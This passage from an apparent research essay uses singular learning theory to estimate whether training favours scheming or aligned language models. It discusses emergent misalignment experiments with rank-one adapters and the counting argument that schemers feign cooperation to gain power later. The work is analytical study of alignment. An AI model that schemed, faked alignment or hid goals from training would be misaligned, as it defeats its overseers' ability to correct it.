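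*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some drawn by a sampler according to volume and others trained with AdamW, a common optimizer that combines Adam with weight decay. After both groups had memorized additional noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95% on the original task, while the AdamW networks scored about 75%. The sampled networks also spread their computation over more independent directions in their weight matrices, both before and after the noise. Training and volume sampling had reached equally accurate solutions with different internal structure, a kind of difference that a ranking of mechanisms would need to predict.

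Weight decay could account for some of this, but so could the way Adam adjusts each weight's step to the size of its recent gradients. Scherlis and Belrose regard Adam as a rough form of natural gradient descent, which takes its steps in function space rather than weight space. The number of weight settings that express a function doesn't matter there, so such an optimizer should respond less to volume. They suggest this may be one reason adaptive optimizers often generalize worse than SGD.

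The available measurements don't clearly support this explanation. Mingard and colleagues found only slight differences between optimizers. In the experiments described next, SGD generally reached solutions with smaller volumes than AdamW did on handwritten digits.

### How volumes change with the amount of data

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, asked why training on a small dataset never produces the better networks that a large dataset would. They trained the same architecture on different amounts of data, then measured every network's volume using only the loss on the small dataset. The volume was the size of the region around a network where that loss stayed below 0.1 (0.01 for modular arithmetic), estimated from 500 random directions.

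Networks trained on 60 handwritten digits reached 67.5% accuracy on new images, and networks trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. Both kinds of network fit the 60 digits, but the ones trained on only those 60 had much larger volumes. Other image datasets gave the same result. The more accurate solutions were sharp, and training on 60 digits did not find them.

As the dataset grew, the volumes of the trained networks shrank by a power law. For the digit network, the largest distance one could move in any sampled direction was proportional to the number of examples to the power −0.18. With about 235,000 weights, ten times as much data therefore reduces the estimated volume by roughly 43,000 orders of magnitude. Lowering the loss threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the digit network's exponent from −0.18 to −0.26. For small photographs, the exponent was −0.34.

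These results are consistent with training favouring larger volumes, but they test this only weakly. As with the poisoned networks, the network that has to meet more requirements would have the smaller volume whatever rule training follows. Measurements along random directions also provide little information about free directions, as noted earlier.

In modular arithmetic and in a task with points on two spirals, however, training sometimes found solutions with smaller volumes than those found with larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there could be so many of these small-volume solutions that their total volume is large. On a fixed dataset, smaller batches and an optimizer designed to seek flat regions both led to larger volumes, so the volume depends on the training method as well as the data.

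Their most awkward result for the hypothesis comes from grokking. When they extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes, the volume fell steadily while test accuracy rose and the training loss barely changed. They consider this compatible with the hypothesis because training finds the large region first. But sampling by volume wouldn't favour moving from a large region to a small one at equal loss. In the earlier grokking experiment, estimates of λ fell as the network generalized, which suggests that the volume grew. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different networks and a region can have a lower λ and still be smaller at a fixed tolerance, but they do show that the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

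### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, accepts that SGD is close enough to Bayesian sampling, but argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. What a network learns from limited data depends on the prior and on which function each weight setting computes, and the theory's general theorems make few assumptions about either. The theorems show that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ once there is enough data, but not that those solutions are simple in any ordinary sense.

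Skalse illustrates this with a polynomial of degree four. Its constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to a product of five weights for x⁴. Skalse argues that, given one data point at (1, 1), the solution with the lowest λ is the complicated x⁴.

The example doesn't quite work as intended, because λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the family, including x⁴ and the constant function 1. If the data come from one of these polynomials over a range of inputs, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each error contributes 1/2 to λ, however many weights are multiplied together to form the coefficient. The multiplicity is higher for the constant (11, compared with 7 for x⁴), which shifts the odds slightly toward the simpler function. Skalse's general point still holds, because the blend of a simple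 function and a random table described earlier gives the table the lower λ.

Murfet replied that λ measures complexity relative to a particular model, not a function's complexity in the abstract. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how models with more weights than data can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* similarly suggested stating at the outset what people want from the theory and what it currently offers.

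Liam Carroll, who wrote an online introduction to the theory, called the polynomial pathological and expected λ to track simplicity reasonably well in practice. Skalse also thinks this is almost certainly true for neural networks, but that it doesn't follow from the theory.

Dmitry Vaintrob disagreed with Skalse about training, arguing that the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling matters much more than many people realize. His evidence was that networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorize instead. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he adds that even for a true Bayesian learner, the large-data formula's error on finite data can be exponentially large in something like the number of weights. The results on guess and check support his first point, at least for small datasets.

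### Reinforcement learning

The experiments above trained networks on fixed datasets. In reinforcement learning, a network receives rewards for its own actions, so its current behaviour determines what it learns from next, and there is no fixed loss surface on which to compare two regions. Suppose two strategies earn the same reward and a model starts by using one 90% of the time. On average, the reward pushes the model toward neither strategy, so apart from random drift it will tend to keep its starting proportions, regardless of the volume each strategy occupies in weight space. A strategy that the model never tries earns no reward, however large its volume.

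For language models, reinforcement learning also starts from weights that earlier training has shaped, so the relevant prior is concentrated around those weights. A mechanism that has a large volume under the original random initialization may have very little volume near them.

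## At the dataset sizes of large models, how small a loss gap outweighs a coefficient gap?

Even if training followed the posterior exactly, two mechanisms in a large language model would rarely have identical losses. We therefore need to know how close their losses must be for the learning coefficient to determine which one the posterior favors.

### The break-even loss gap

Suppose one mechanism has the lower coefficient and its rival has the lower loss. Setting the log odds to zero gives the loss gap at which the two are equally probable:

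ΔL = Δλ · ln(n) / n

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* gives an equivalent condition, in which the posterior switches to the better-fitting solution once ln(n)/n falls below ΔL/Δλ. The values below, in nats per example, are calculated from this formula, not measured from any model.

| Examples (n) | Δλ = 1 | Δλ = 10 | Δλ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.007 | 0.07 | 7 |
| 10⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 |
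| 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

For a language model, n counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model learns to predict. At 10¹³ tokens, constraining one more weight adds 1/2 to λ and lowers the log odds by about 15 nats. The constraint offsets this if it improves the prediction of 150 of the ten trillion tokens by 0.1 nats each.

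The constants matter less at these dataset sizes than they did in small networks. Chen and colleagues keep them as a term Δc, so the break-even loss gap is (Δλ · ln n + Δc)/n. Even if the constants gave one mechanism an advantage of a million nats, a loss gap of 10⁻⁷ would cancel it at 10¹³ tokens.

### A fault on one token in a million

Suppose a mechanism predicts as well as its rival except on one token in a million, where its loss is 0.1 nats higher. This is about the difference between giving the correct token a probability of 45% and giving it 50%. Averaged over all tokens, the loss gap is 10⁻⁷ nats.

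At 10¹³ tokens, the fault occurs ten million times and adds a million nats to the total loss. To offset this, the mechanism's coefficient would have to be about 33,000 lower than its rival's, which corresponds to about 67,000 fewer constrained weights. In a network with a trillion weights, that is only one weight in 15 million.

With a smaller coefficient advantage of 1,000, the faulty mechanism would be more probable only up to about 260 billion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens passes that point in the first 2% of its training.

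However, the formula probably overstates the penalty for the rival's extra weights. If the rival uses them only on the rare tokens, only ten million tokens constrain them. With a curvature of about 1 on those tokens and a prior of similar width, each unit of λ adds a penalty of ln(10⁷) ≈ 16 nats instead of 30, so the same fault would offset a coefficient gap of about 62,000.

### How much data large models train on

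Several developers of open models have disclosed how many tokens they used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
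| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 36 |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 40 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 17 trillion | 43 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 25 trillion | 208 |
| K2-Horizon, "7B" model | 9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 2,400 |

For a coefficient gap of 10, the break-even loss gap at these sizes is between 0.9 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per token.

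Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, uses much less data than pretraining. For supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives sequence counts and lengths that multiply to about 70 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports 330 billion for its largest model. At 70 billion tokens, the break-even loss gap for Δλ = 10 is about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

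The data for one kind of behavior can be much smaller still. Nemotron 3 Ultra's fine-tuning included about 45,000 safety examples in English, plus about 15,000 translated examples in each of six other languages. The translations probably add little independent evidence. With n = 45,000, a coefficient gap of 10 offsets a loss gap of 0.0024 nats per complete example. Coefficients therefore matter more for behavior that only a small part of the training data covers.

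But the prior also matters more when n is small, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* points out. It derives the same free energy formula for reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. The same break-even calculation applies, but the constant terms could easily outweigh a coefficient gap of 10.

### Whether there are enough tokens per weight

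The formula describes the limit in which n grows while the network's size stays fixed. Large models are well short of that limit because they are trained on only tens of tokens per weight.

A typical network drawn from the posterior has an excess loss of about λ/n. If λ were as high as half the number of weights, this would be 0.024 nats per token for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.0002 for the smaller K2-Horizon model. Real coefficients are probably much lower. But the volume law has to hold at the tolerance the posterior reaches, and at 0.024 nats the volume may still be shrinking at a different rate from the one λ describes.

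A low ratio of examples to weights doesn't necessarily invalidate the formula. The largest linear networks that Furman and Lau tested had 100 million weights and only a million examples, and the estimated coefficients still followed the theoretical ones. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 16,000 times as many weights and isn't linear, so this is only modest evidence that the formula holds for it.

The ratio also doesn't show differences within a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro divides most layers into 384 specialized subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to six of them. If the tokens are evenly spread, each expert processes about 500 billion of the 33 trillion. This lowers the penalty for constraining one of an expert's weights from about 15.6 nats to 13.5.

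### Correlated and repeated tokens

The theorem requires independent examples, and tokens in the same document are not independent. This changes the break-even gap less than one might expect, because we can count documents as the examples instead. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its token losses add up to its loss on the whole document.

Because tokens within a document are dependent, n could count documents instead of tokens. If each document has 1,000 tokens, 10¹³ tokens become 10¹⁰ examples, but the loss gap per example is also 1,000 times as large, so the product of n and the loss gap is unchanged. Only the logarithm of n falls, from 30 to 23, which lowers the break-even loss gap per token by about a quarter.

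Further passes over the same data add to the training loss but provide no new evidence about the data distribution. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists 191 billion tokens of mathematical training examples used five times and 59 billion tokens of code examples used six times. For such data, the number of distinct tokens is a better guide than the total number processed to how well a finding would hold on new text.

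### Data seen once, and training that stops early

Pretraining uses most data only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, trained on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of more than 32 trillion. The posterior depends on all of these tokens together, but each training step uses only the current batch.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's largest batch has 94.4 million tokens. At that size, a fault on one token in a million appears about 94 times per step, so training gets a small but steady signal to correct it. A fault on one token in ten billion would appear in only about one batch in a hundred.

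Weight decay can also erase what a model learned from earlier batches, because it shrinks their contributions to the weights over roughly 1/(learning rate × decay strength) steps. With *K2-Horizon*'s settings, this is about 3.3 trillion tokens for the largest model, or about a fifth of its pretraining data, and 1.1 trillion for the 7B model, or about a twentieth. If older tokens counted for nothing, the effective n would be 5 to 20 times smaller. That probably exaggerates the effect, since later data can reinforce the same mechanism.

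Pretraining also usually ends before the weights reach a minimum. All the K2-Horizon models except the smallest finish pretraining at their peak learning rate, and the developers then average the last few saved versions and lower the learning rate in the next stage. The theory compares the lowest loss in each region, but the loss gap at the end of training may only reflect which mechanism the network has learned more completely.

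### Noise as a temperature

The noise in SGD can also lower the effective n. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes this noise with an effective temperature that rises with the learning rate. As in the SGLD sampler, a higher temperature spreads the weights as if there were fewer examples.

The formula changes in a simple way. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) writes the free energy at inverse temperature β as

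n · L + (λ/β) · log n

If β = 0.001, differences in λ count a thousand times as much relative to differences in loss. Apart from a change in the logarithm, this is the same as dividing n by a thousand.

For plain SGD we can estimate the size of the effect. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as Ignashin and colleagues assume, the variance in a curved direction settles near η/(2B), where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. A posterior from n tokens would have a variance of 1/(nh) in a direction with curvature h. These are equal when

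n = 2B / (ηh)

SGD becomes unstable when ηh exceeds 2, so the effective n in the steepest usable direction is about one batch. With 94 million tokens per batch, the effective n is about 10¹⁰ in directions with 1% of that curvature. It is therefore reasonable to consider an effective n of 10¹⁰ for a dataset of 10¹³ tokens, although no single temperature applies to every direction.

This is still only a rough guide, because the models above use AdamW or Muon, which rescale their steps. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) notes that researchers often assume the temperature is proportional to η/B, but cites layer-by-layer measurements that show a more complex relationship. If the temperature were proportional to η/B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tenfold reduction in learning rate near the end of training would also lower the temperature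 tenfold.

The next table shows what happens if the effective n is a thousand times smaller. The middle columns give the break-even loss gap for Δλ = 10, and the last two give the coefficient gap that a loss gap of 10⁻⁷ would offset.

| Tokens (n) | Loss gap at n | Loss gap at n/1,000 | Coefficient gap at n | Coefficient gap at n/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 | 0.007 |
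| 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 395 | 0.5 |
| 10¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 33,000 | 43 |

The break-even loss gap grows by a factor of about 700. The gap is still tiny at 10¹³ tokens, but the fault on one token in a million now offsets a coefficient gap of only 43 instead of 33,000. So whether a ranking by λ holds despite small differences in behavior depends heavily on the effective n, which nobody can yet calculate for a large model.

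### How nearly equal two losses can be

At 10¹³ tokens, a coefficient gap of 10 decides the outcome only if the two mechanisms' total losses over the dataset differ by less than 300 nats. Ordinary numerical error is far larger. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that pretraining with 4-bit arithmetic typically raised the loss by about 0.3% compared with 16-bit arithmetic, which is a few thousandths of a nat per token. Rounding would affect both mechanisms, but for the coefficient gap to decide the outcome, it would have to raise their losses equally to within about one part in 100 million.

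Even when two mechanisms have the same expected loss, λ generally decides between them only if they also make nearly the same prediction on every token. Suppose their losses on individual tokens differ at random by about 0.01 nats. Over 10¹³ independent tokens, chance alone would typically produce a total difference of about 32,000 nats, as much as a coefficient gap of 1,000 would. This difference grows with the square root of n, while the effect of λ grows only with log n. Watanabe's condition on how much the excess loss may vary between examples rules out such cases.

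Two mechanisms could have exactly the same training loss if they differ only in parts that never affect the output on training data, such as a rule for situations that training doesn't include. They could also have the same loss if they compute the same function in different ways, like the two tanh solutions that share an exact zero-loss path.

A network with spare capacity can also remove a loss gap by repairing the fault that causes it. Suppose correcting a fault on one token in a million takes 1,000 more constrained weights, which adds 500 to λ. At 10¹³ tokens, the increase in λ raises the free energy by about 15,000 nats, but the lower loss reduces it by a million. The posterior would strongly favor the repaired version, which no longer has a higher loss than its rival, though its advantage in λ is smaller by 500. A loss gap is decisive only if any repair would add too much to λ to be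 favored, or if training doesn't find the repair. Otherwise, the coefficients to compare are those of the two mechanisms with their repairs included.

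## How much of a large model's learning coefficient could its goals account for?

Two models could have the same knowledge and skills, and so the same training loss, but pursue different goals. The gap between their learning coefficients would depend on how many weights each goal constrains. In a model with a trillion weights, this gap is probably a tiny share of the total coefficient. But the posterior odds depend on the gap's absolute size, not its share of the total.

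### The coefficient of a whole language model

The learning coefficient λ can't exceed half the number of weights, so the upper bound for a model with a trillion weights is 5 × 10¹¹. Nobody knows how far below this bound a real language model's λ is. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ to be in the hundreds for Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, but they list these values as unrealistic.

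Urdshals and colleagues' sampler settings could not have produced much larger values. They used nβ = 30, so each estimate is 30 times the average excess loss per token. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and guessing evenly among them gives a loss of 10.8 nats. An estimate above 325 would require the sampled networks to predict worse than an even guess, whatever the true λ. They also cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the sampling temperature acts like the resolution of an image, so sampling at a high temperature misses fine structure in the loss.

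*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) lists other gaps in earlier work on models of this size. Researchers had no independently identified mechanism to test the estimates on and no standard for how far the sampler may move the weights. They also had not distinguished the estimates from the Fisher information, an older measure of how strongly a model's predictions respond to each weight.

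### Pointing to a concept the model already has

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger divides a model into three parts: a world model, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any model that does well on hard tasks needs the first two, so he assumes they are about equally complex in all the models he compares, which leaves the goal as the main difference.

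The goal doesn't need to contain a full description of what the model pursues. If the world model already represents honesty, for example, making honesty the goal only requires a link from that representation to the part of the model that chooses actions. Hubinger calls such a link a pointer. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, or 14 nats, which is close to the roughly 15 nats it takes to constrain a single weight at 10¹³ tokens.

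A pointer that works in every situation may add much more to the learning coefficient. Hubinger compares the problem to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This simple rule usually picks out the mother, but fixing the cases where it fails requires more facts about what a mother is. He expects gradient descent to take a long time to find a pointer that survives difficult tests.

Hubinger also asks how strongly training favors scheming models over models with the intended goals, and contrasts an advantage of 10 bits with one of 10,000. If these are bits of posterior odds, we can convert them into differences in the learning coefficient λ. At 10¹³ tokens, each constrained weight shifts the odds by about 22 bits, so a 10-bit advantage is smaller than the effect of one weight. A 10,000-bit advantage corresponds to a difference in λ of about 230, or about 460 constrained weights.

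### A link with 20,000 numbers

A neural network can't store a pointer as a 20-bit address. In a simple picture, each concept corresponds to a direction among the network's internal activations, and the link has to detect one direction and write to another. It can do this by adding a rank-one matrix to one of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + b·aᵀ

The vector a measures how strongly the concept is present, and b determines what the network does in response. If the network's activations have 10,000 dimensions, each vector has 10,000 numbers. Doubling a and halving b changes nothing, so the link has 19,999 independent numbers. With the rest of the network held fixed, the link can add at most about 10,000 to λ.

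This is 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the ceiling for a trillion weights. But at 10¹³ tokens, each unit of λ contributes about 30 nats, so the whole link contributes about 300,000 nats. If one model needs all these constraints and another equally accurate model needs none, the formula favors the second by odds of 10¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

The next table applies the same calculation to other ways of storing a goal. A constant push along one direction takes one number per dimension. The last row covers a goal that needs a separate link in each of a thousand situations.

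| What the goal constrains | Numbers | Largest addition to λ | Share of ceiling | Nats at 10¹³ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 1 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 15 |
| A constant push | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 |
| One rank-one link | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 |
| A thousand links | 20 million | 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 million |

These are upper limits, and the real values could be lower. If only the 70 billion tokens of a fine-tuning stage constrain the link, it accounts for 250,000 nats instead of 300,000. Shallow constraints also account for fewer nats. With a prior of standard deviation 1 and a curvature of only 10⁻¹⁰ in each direction, 20,000 constraints account for about 69,000 nats at 10¹³ tokens.

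Only the difference between two goals affects their relative odds. If both need a link of the same size, the link doesn't change the odds. If one needs 200 more constrained numbers than the other, its learning coefficient is higher by 100, which favors the other goal by 3,000 nats. The goal with more constrained numbers would make up for this if its loss were lower by just 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

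Current estimators probably couldn't detect a gap of this size. If the model's true λ is a billion, a 1% sampling bias would be a thousand times the contribution of a full rank-one link.

### Small adapters and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments show how few trained numbers can change a model's behavior across many topics. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains only a small addition, called an adapter, to some of its matrices. The smallest standard adapter is a rank-one matrix, like the link above.

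Researchers have used such adapters to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave harmfully on other topics. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in 2025 with rank-one adapters. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a language model with 14 billion weights. They trained one rank-one adapter, with on the order of 10,000 numbers, on risky financial advice. They then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and used another language model to judge the answers.

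The share of misaligned answers rose sharply once training on risky advice began. A larger adapter, with rank 32 and applied to all the targeted matrices, gave similar results. The smaller adapter, with about a millionth as many parameters as the model, was therefore enough to produce harmful answers outside the training topic. However, a standard test with harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment.

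The effect was also fragile. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to undo most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared. The direction of the adapter's weights also turned suddenly during the first round of training, but not in later rounds. These results make it doubtful that the adapter had switched the model from one stable goal to another.

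Emergent misalignment is still a useful case for a ranking by volume, because a narrow solution could also fit the training data. A model could learn to give harmful advice about money and stay harmless elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues have argued that the broad solution, where the model becomes harmful across topics, is easier to induce than the narrow one (reported in Li, Dai and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). We would expect this if the narrow solution needs extra constraints to limit the harm to one topic.

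Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternatives by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run with similar or lower training loss and better alignment on other topics. The broad solution may therefore have more volume near the starting weights, or it may just be easier to reach. Because fine-tuning starts from an already trained model, we can't infer how much volume the narrow solution occupies from a few unsuccessful searches.

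One could compare the two kinds of solution more directly by measuring how large a weight change each needs and how much random noise each tolerates. A smaller change is more probable under a prior centered on the original weights, and greater tolerance to noise suggests a wider low-loss region. But both measurements depend on the constants in the volume law as well as on λ. Urdshals and colleagues found that the Pythia models' tolerance to noise generally fell as the estimated λ rose when the noise was proportional to each weight. The relation was less clear when the noise was the same size for every weight, probably because the weights changed size during training.

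### Thirteen trained numbers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model by changing even fewer numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built adapters from the main directions of the model's frozen matrices and some fixed random matrices, and trained only the coefficients that combine them. Training 13 coefficients raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

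Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of coefficients, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes a model learn every detail of the example answers, while a reward indicates only which of the model's own answers were good. The number of weights needed to change a behavior therefore depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

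This experiment changed a skill rather than a goal, and the model could already solve most of the problems. The 13 numbers may have adjusted how the model used its existing abilities, much as a pointer would use an existing concept. Larger models also needed smaller updates to reach a given share of their best performance, which we would expect if they already contained more of what the task requires.

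Urdshals and colleagues describe an older result of the same kind, in which training 200 numbers was enough to bring a language model with 335 million weights to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Researchers call the smallest sufficient number the intrinsic dimension of the task. Urdshals and colleagues write that it is unclear how intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model.

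### What adapter size reveals about λ

Geometry gives a reason to expect some relation. In three-dimensional space, a randomly placed line usually meets a given plane but misses a given line. More generally, if a task imposes c independent constraints, a search through fewer than c randomly chosen dimensions will usually miss the exact solutions. The success of a very small adapter therefore suggests that the task adds few constraints beyond those the original model already satisfies.

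But this applies only to exact solutions, and 91% accuracy leaves a wide margin. A search with too few dimensions to hit the surface of exact solutions can still hit the thick region around it. λ describes how that region shrinks as the margin goes to zero, so the fact that 13 numbers are enough doesn't imply that λ rises by at most 6.5.

Even within the adapter's own weight space, λ depends on more than the number of trained weights. A rank-one adapter at width 10,000 has λ ≈ 10,000 if it has to make one particular nonzero change and the data can reveal any error in that change. If it has to make no change, the excess loss near a = b = 0 is proportional to |a|²|b|², as with the idle tanh unit. Setting either vector to zero then makes the excess loss zero, and λ is 5,000. Making the change therefore adds about 5,000 to λ, although all 20,000 weights are trainable in both cases.

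λ also depends on the data. If the inputs to the matrix vary in only 1,000 of their 10,000 dimensions, the rest of a has no effect on the output. λ is then about 5,500 for the adapter in use and 500 for the idle one. Similarly, *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concludes in general terms that the complexity of what an adapter learns depends on which changes to the matrix affect its outputs on the data, and that the number of trained weights only partly describes it.

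The relation is even weaker when all the model's weights can vary. Suppose any small change to a full 10,000-by-10,000 matrix W raises the loss. Its 100 million entries then contribute 50 million to λ, both before and after we add a rank-one link. The link changes the values the entries must have, but not how many of them the loss constrains. The limit of 10,000 is therefore appropriate only for a link whose weights the loss would otherwise leave unconstrained.

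A tiny change can also affect λ far more than its size suggests. Imagine a network with two circuits that compute the same output, one using 10 weights and the other 1,000. A single further weight, s, mixes them:

output = (1 − s) · small circuit + s · large circuit

At s = 0 the large circuit is idle, and λ is 5.5 if all the weights have independent effects. At s = 1 the small circuit is idle, and λ is 500.5. Changing this one number therefore raises λ by 495, a difference of about 15,000 nats at 10¹³ tokens, without changing the output. If a goal determines which of a model's existing circuits it uses, the coefficient gap could be much larger than the number of weights that store the goal would suggest.

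### Goals without a separate share

All these budgets assume we can tell which weights belong to a goal. A model might instead have many habits that depend on the situation, with no shared component that stores a goal. Hubinger accepts that real models will probably be messy, but thinks his analysis could still indicate how much of each kind of motive to expect.

Emergent misalignment looks more like a collection of habits than a single switch. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, questions closer to the examples got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models. Li and colleagues found no such trend when they told a model to act as an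 evil character, so they reject the explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona.

Rewriting content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that distinguished misaligned answers. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical). The directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned, while removing the medical-advice direction made it less misaligned.

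Other evidence suggests that a model's different characters share some of the mechanisms they use to make choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's activations linked to the preferences of its usual assistant character, then tested that direction while the model played six different personas. When the model chose between two tasks, pushing its activations along this direction changed the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to 0.95, averaged over the personas. On open-ended prompts, the same push appeared to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

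This direction may represent something like "what the current character prefers", with the prompt supplying the content. The paper also considers that it may track how closely the model follows the persona prompt. In either case, weights that every persona uses contribute nothing to the gap between one goal and another. The gap would come from whatever makes the model adopt one character by default, and from the exceptions that character needs.

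If there are many of those exceptions, the budget could be much larger than it is for a single link. A thousand separate links would allow a gap of up to 10 million. Even if each link were active on only one token in a thousand, the total limit would still be about 230 million nats.

Even if a goal is spread out in this way, the difference in λ between two complete models is well defined, because λ is a property of each whole solution and can be defined without isolating a goal component. But that difference would include the effects of every other difference between the models, as well as their goals.

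## What would a ranking by volume imply for aligned and scheming models?

If a complete scheming model and a complete aligned model reach the same training loss, their volumes determine which one the posterior favors. People who disagree about scheming usually count goals or compare program lengths, but their arguments can be restated fairly directly in terms of volume.

### Counting goals

The best-known reason to expect schemers is the counting argument. As Carlsmith presents it, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, because doing well now may help it gain power later, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that do well.

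Hubinger illustrates the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants what God wants, Martin Luther because he wants to find out what it asks and do it, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to avoid hell. There is one Christ and a few possible Luthers, but an enormous number of possible Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

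The following calculation comes from the odds formula, not from these writers. Suppose N different final goals each give a scheming model its own region of weight space, and these regions have equal losses, learning coefficients and constants. The posterior probability of scheming is the sum over the regions, so the log odds of scheming rise by log N. A million goals add 13.8 nats. At 10¹³ tokens, a learning coefficient gap of only 0.46 has the same effect, which is slightly less than the effect of constraining one weight.

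Strictly, N is a ratio, because several goals might also make a model behave well without scheming. The goals won't all have the same λ either. Suppose a million goals each constrain one more weight than the simplest goal does. At 10¹³ tokens, the million together have about a third of the simplest goal's volume, so a long list of separate goals adds little.

### Weights that the goal leaves free

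Goals that vary continuously can add much more. Suppose a schemer can vary the k weights that encode its final goal without changing its outputs in training, while an aligned model must keep the corresponding weights fixed. The schemer's λ is then lower by k/2. At 10¹³ tokens, each free weight adds 15 nats, so 100 free weights add 1,500.

The two calculations are connected because the data confine a constrained weight to a range of roughly 1/√n, and a free weight covers about √n ranges of that size. One free weight is therefore equivalent to about three million separate goals.

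Hubinger gives a reason to expect this freedom. Once a model cooperates with training for the sake of a long-term goal, it performs equally well whether that goal concerns gold coins, stamps or paperclips. The training loss then no longer affects the goal, and only regularization, such as weight decay, still does. If a goal is a link with 20,000 numbers, as in the earlier picture, freeing the 10,000 that pick out the concept would lower λ by about 5,000.

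But the goal would have to have almost no effect on the model's outputs. A weight is fully free only if changing it alters the loss by less than about 10⁻¹³ nats per token. With a prior of standard deviation 1, a nearly free weight with a curvature of 10⁻¹⁰ has an advantage of 11.5 nats, compared with 15 for a fully free weight.

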